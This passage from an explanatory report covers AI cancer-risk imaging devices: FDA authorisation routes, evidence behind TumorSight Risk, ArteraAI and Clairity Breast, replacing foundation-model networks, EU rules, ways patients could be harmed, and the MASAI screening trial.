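| Exclusions | Scans removed and the reason, or "none" |
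| Affected tests | Kidney cancer survival in TumorImagingBench |

A hospital can fill in most of these fields without releasing any scans. It could look for copies by computing perceptual hashes of its own images and comparing them with the hashes that Kirchhoff and colleagues made available through a website. Hashing misses some copies, so the record should say which method the hospital used and when it ran the search. Hashing also cannot detect two different scans of the same person. To find those, the hospital would have to compare coded patient numbers with the other institution, or ask a trusted third party to do so.

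## From research model to authorised medical device

In October 2026 the FDA cleared TumorSight Risk, software that uses a breast MRI scan to estimate how likely a patient's cancer is to return. Few imaging biomarkers for prognosis have reached this stage. The published account of the clearance doesn't mention a foundation model, and only one similar product on the US market comes close to using one.

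### TumorSight Risk

The clearance covers adults with stage I to IIIA breast cancer that is hormone receptor-positive and HER2-negative, the most common type, according to OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026). The software combines the MRI scan with pathology and clinical data to produce a score from 0 to 100, a risk category, and estimates of recurrence-free survival at five and ten years. Doctors are supposed to weigh the result alongside other information about the patient and the tumour.

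SimBioSys, the product's developer, supported it with a retrospective study of 2,138 patients from several centres. The researchers specified the main analysis in advance and were blinded.

| | Low risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,815 | 323 |
| Recurrence-free at five years (95% interval) | 95.5% (94.6–96.3%) | 89.6% (86.4–92.6%) |
| Recurrence-free at ten years (95% interval) | 88.9% (86.5–90.9%) | 69.6% (59.1–77.9%) |

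The hazard ratio between the groups was 2.81, and it fell to 2.18 (1.35 to 3.52) after adjustment for clinical factors. This is better evidence than there is for FMCIB that the score adds information to those factors. But the adjustment used tumour stage and apparently not volume, so a finer measure of size could explain part of the remaining association. A hazard ratio also doesn't show how many treatment decisions the score would improve.

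The risk categories separate patients less sharply than the hazard ratio might suggest. Out of 1,000 similar patients, the software would label about 151 high-risk, and 16 of them would have a recurrence within five years. Of the 849 labelled low-risk, 38 would also have a recurrence in that time. About seven in ten recurrences would therefore occur in the low-risk group, and about nine in ten high-risk patients would have no recurrence within five years.

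The ten-year figures are less certain because only 167 high-risk patients remained in the analysis after year five. The product also has an intermediate category, but the reported results divide patients into only two groups.

### Permission for one stated use

Most AI tools that help radiologists find abnormalities reach the US market through the 510(k) route, as Grant and colleagues explain. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. If no such device exists, the company can make a De Novo request. The FDA then defines a new type of device and sets the conditions for it, and companies can compare later products with the first one.

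ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the risk that prostate cancer will spread, was authorised through the De Novo route in July 2025. ArteraAI Breast was authorised in May 2026 as substantially equivalent to it, based on the kind of software and its purpose. Artera still had to submit separate evidence from breast cancer patients. The prostate software analyses needle biopsies, while the breast software analyses tissue removed in surgery.

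The FDA authorises a product for a stated use, with stated patients and inputs, rather than a pretrained network for whatever people may later build on it. Publishing FMCIB's weights, for example, did not give hospitals an authorised nodule test. A company that wanted to sell one would have to choose the patients and the cut-off, then validate the test.

Clairity Breast, filed under the name Allix5, has a narrow stated use. It estimates the probability of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years of a screening mammogram. The FDA order (2025) limits it to directly acquired two-dimensional images from two Hologic systems. Radiologists should consider the output only after they have finished interpreting the mammogram. The device is not intended to detect cancer, and devices of this type are not intended to inform cancer treatment.

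### Which products use a foundation model

| Product | Authorised output | Main test | How the source describes the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TumorSight Risk | Recurrence-free survival, from MRI and other data | 2,138 patients | "Spatial AI modeling" |
| ArteraAI Prostate | Ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, from biopsy slides | 886 patients, three US sites | Deep learning trained on patients' actual outcomes |
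| ArteraAI Breast | Five- and ten-year risk of metastasis, from surgical slides, age, tumour size and lymph nodes | 1,271 patients, three sites | Image features from self-supervised learning |
| Clairity Breast | Five-year risk of breast cancer, from a mammogram | 77,511 exams, 44,112 patients, five US sites | Deep learning trained on mammograms with known outcomes |

ArteraAI Breast comes closest to being an authorised device built on a foundation model. The FDA's *510(k) SUBSTANTIAL EQUIVALENCE DETERMINATION DECISION SUMMARY* describes its self-supervised features and a locked algorithm, which doesn't keep learning after release. But self-supervised training alone doesn't make a network a foundation model, and the FDA's description doesn't establish that this one learned from varied images or serves many tasks. Artera sells tests for two cancers, but the FDA's comparison of them doesn't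 describe a shared network.

The clearest example of a foundation model in an authorised product is Aidoc's rib fracture tool, which is not a cancer biomarker. Aidoc, which sells software for sorting urgent scans, announced in 2025 that the FDA had cleared the tool, built on the company's foundation model, CARE. The tool moves scans with a suspected fracture up the radiologist's list.

Both Artera tests separated patients by risk. The FDA reports that in the prostate study, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category. For breast cancer, the five-year risks were 8.7% and 0.9%, according to *ArteraAI Breast*, a page by Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records.

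Artera chose the cut-off for the breast test partly to make both risk groups large enough for later validation, so a patient just above the cut-off does not necessarily have a high enough risk to justify the side effects of chemotherapy.

### Replacing the network under a product

A company normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission in advance. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, reissued in August 2025, asks for:

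- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making the change, including the data, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

The changes must keep the device within its authorised use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the company can't release it under the plan.

Artera's plans for its prostate and breast products both cover additional scanners, and the breast plan also covers additional file formats. Neither description includes replacing the network that extracts the image features, so Artera would probably need a new submission to do that.

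#### Why old classifiers fail on new embeddings

The numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning across networks. In the earlier example of a linear probe, nodule A had the embedding (0.9, 0.2), and weights of 2 and −1 gave it an 83% probability of cancer. A new network might encode the same information in the opposite order, as (0.2, 0.9). The old weights would then give the same nodule a 38% probability.

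Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested whether different models group the same images as similar. For each image, they listed the ten most similar images according to each of two models and counted how many appeared on both lists. Across 18 public models, the two lists for a chest X-ray had an average of only 0.9 images in common. The overlap was higher for tissue images, at three out of ten.

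When agreement between models is low, a search for similar patients could return very different people after an update, and a nearest-neighbour predictor like the one in TumorImagingBench could base its predictions on very different patients. Low agreement doesn't mean that one of the models is bad. On chest X-rays, agreement had no significant association with accuracy and depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the disease.

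Linear classifiers were much easier to rescue. The team processed 4,096 unlabelled chest X-rays with both networks and looked for the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖W nᵢ − oᵢ‖²

Here nᵢ and oᵢ are the new and old networks' embeddings of image i. In the nodule example, W would swap the two numbers back. The old classifier can then use the converted embeddings without any new labels. Classifiers for 14 chest findings kept an average of 98.7% of their original AUC.

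That is encouraging, but the experiment covered findings on chest X-rays rather than tumour biomarkers, and AUC can stay the same when probabilities shift. If the conversion lowered every probability by 0.01, no patient could reach EAGLE's upper cut-off of 0.995, and the test would never give a positive result.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that under FDA guidance, a company can specify in advance a planned replacement of the underlying model and the protocol for validating it. They also suggest checking on unlabelled images whether the new model returns the same neighbours. That would be a simple way to detect possible problems, but it could not replace testing the finished product, including its calibration and cut-offs, on patients with known outcomes.

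If ten products used the same network, each would need its own test, because a conversion that works for one predictor may fail for another. The manufacturers could run the new version on stored images, so even a ten-year risk score wouldn't need another ten years of follow-up. But a company that used the same patients' images to approve every update would gradually favour versions that happened to suit those patients, so it would need to set aside some patients' images for later updates.

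A manufacturer can also keep the old network, since the release of a new foundation model doesn't change a locked product. This avoids the risks of conversion but leaves any known fault in place.

### The position in Europe

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark. Software that analyses scans comes under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that analyses tissue slides generally comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which covers tests on samples taken from the body and has applied since May 2022. Products that inform cancer diagnosis or treatment generally need an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. Artera (2026) announced in May that its prostate biopsy test had recently received CE marking.

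The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a second set of rules to medical device law. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer will then have duties concerning training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the 2024 text, these duties start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. As of December 2026, these devices are therefore still regulated mainly under medical device law.

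The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them in August 2026. These rules probably don't cover a network like FMCIB, which only outputs embeddings, because the Commission's guidelines focus on models that took a very large amount of computing to train and can generate text, images or video.

Responsibility rests mostly with the company that makes the device. For high-risk products, the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between that company and the suppliers of its AI components, but it exempts suppliers that release a component under a free and open-source licence. If a company builds a cancer test on such a component, the supplier may have no duty to tell it about faults.

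### How patients could come to harm

The FDA's order for Clairity Breast lists several ways such a device could harm patients. A falsely high score could lead to needless scans or preventive treatment, and a falsely low one could cause a patient to miss scans or treatment they need. The study behind the device gives some idea of how often its scores are wrong.

#### False reassurance and needless procedures

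The FDA's summary of that study appears in Innolitics' *Allix5*. The AUC was 0.70, above the study's target of 0.64, which was based on traditional risk models. But 439 of the exams came from patients who were diagnosed with cancer soon after the same mammogram. Without those exams, the AUC fell to 0.66. The lower figure is more relevant to prevention, since patients who already have cancer need treatment rather than a risk prediction.

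Patients may mistake even a correct low score for no risk. Excluding current cancers, about 6 in 1,000 exams in the lowest-scoring tenth were followed by breast cancer within five years. The FDA warns that patients might skip standard screening after a low score.

In the highest-scoring tenth, the device predicted an average risk of 8.7%, but the observed risk was 5.7%. The FDA reasons that this overestimate may not change care much, because guidelines already recommend extra measures at thresholds such as 1.7% or 3%. That reasoning is sensible for a decision about another scan, but less reassuring if a patient uses the number itself to decide on a preventive drug. The label therefore advises caution with scores above 5%.

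#### Wrong treatment

TumorSight Risk and both Artera tests are authorised as prognostic tools, so a high score doesn't show that chemotherapy would help. A doctor who adds treatment because of the score could expose a patient to side effects without benefit. Withholding treatment after a low score could be worse, given how many recurrences occur in TumorSight's low-risk group.

#### Doctors who defer to the software

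Telling doctors to consider other information doesn't ensure that they will. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

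This was a laboratory exercise, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a clinic. A radiologist reading a mammogram can at least check the suggestion against visible signs, but a doctor who receives a ten-year risk from a tissue slide has much less to check it against.

#### Lower accuracy in some groups

Clairity Breast had an AUC of 0.73 for White patients and 0.67 for Black patients. Excluding current cancers, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.63, and the figure for Black patients was below the study's target for the whole population. Only about 6% of the training exams came from patients recorded as Black, compared with 37% of the exams in the validation study. This might explain the gap, although race was unknown for 30% of the training exams.

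The study also failed to show acceptable calibration for Asian patients, patients under 50, those aged 65 or over, or those with breast implants. Some of these groups were too small to give a clear answer. For example, patients with implants had only 21 cancer-positive exams.

Among patients whom ArteraAI Prostate placed in the "low" risk category, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 9.0% for African American patients and 2.9% for others. The 9.0% figure is higher than the 8.1% average for the whole study, but it is very uncertain because the study included only 72 African American patients. The FDA advises doctors to take this small number into account. A hospital with many African American patients would have good reason to collect more data before relying on the category.

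#### A new scanner

In its main repeatability test, Clairity simulated changes to the images from 102 exams instead of repeating the mammograms. The scores varied by 17.5% on average. For a patient at the 1.7% guideline threshold, that is about 0.3 percentage points either way, enough to change the recommendation.

Artera tested its breast product on two makes of scanner, using 50 samples chosen to include borderline ones. The software classed 25 as high-risk on one scanner and 24 on the other. The similar totals are encouraging for those two scanners, but they don't show whether the same samples were classed as high-risk on both.

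A fault that appears after installation could take years to show up in patient outcomes, because the products predict events five or ten years away. Clairity's monitoring plan therefore tracks changes to the mammography equipment and looks for unusual shifts in each site's scores. Scores can also shift because a clinic starts seeing older patients, so somebody has to investigate each warning.

#### One fault in many tools

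A fault in a shared network could affect every product built on it. No patients in cancer care are known to have been harmed this way, but the mechanism is plausible. In the pathology experiments described earlier, predictors for several diagnoses inherited the shared networks' sensitivity to which hospital an image came from.

Monitoring plans apply to individual products, so a company might discover a fault in a pretrained network without knowing who else uses it. Clairity and Artera both had to give the FDA a software bill of materials, a list of the components in their products. If these lists included the exact version of any pretrained network, the FDA could trace the other products that contain it.

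### What evidence of benefit looks like

None of the main studies behind these products randomly assigned patients to care with or without the software. The MASAI trial in Sweden is an example of what such a comparison requires. To test Transpara, an AI system made specifically to find breast cancer on mammograms, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues enrolled about 106,000 women who attended routine screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

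In the control group, two radiologists examined each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist examined those with scores up to 9, and two examined those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
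| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next round. They matter because some are cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' preset standard that AI-supported screening should not raise the rate by more than 20%.

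The trial shows that using AI this way can save radiologists a lot of time without a large increase in interval cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduces these cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a decrease and an increase. The trial also didn't measure deaths.

The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Counting both kinds of diagnosis, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, so standard screening would probably have found many of the extra 65 in a later round. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds can help to distinguish the two.

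Grant and colleagues describe another randomised trial of a task-specific system, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. Radiologists who used it on chest X-rays found more malignant nodules, with a similar rate of false-positive reports. But the trial took place at one institution and fell short of its planned size, and not every participant had a CT scan to check the result.

As of early December 2026, no randomised trial of a cancer biomarker built on a foundation model appears to have reported results. EAGLE's silent trial is probably the closest, but doctors did not see EAGLE's predictions. Artera trained its models on slides from randomised trials, which provided reliable long-term outcomes, but those trials compared treatments, not care with and without Artera's software.

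A trial comparing care with and without a recurrence score would have to be very large. Suppose doctors gave extra treatment to patients with a high TumorSight score, and this cut their five-year recurrence rate from 10.4% to 7.4%. Only 15% of patients have a high score, so the trial would need about 100,000 patients for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

If researchers randomised only high-scoring patients to receive the extra treatment or not, they would need about 3,800 of them and would have to score roughly 25,000 patients to find them.
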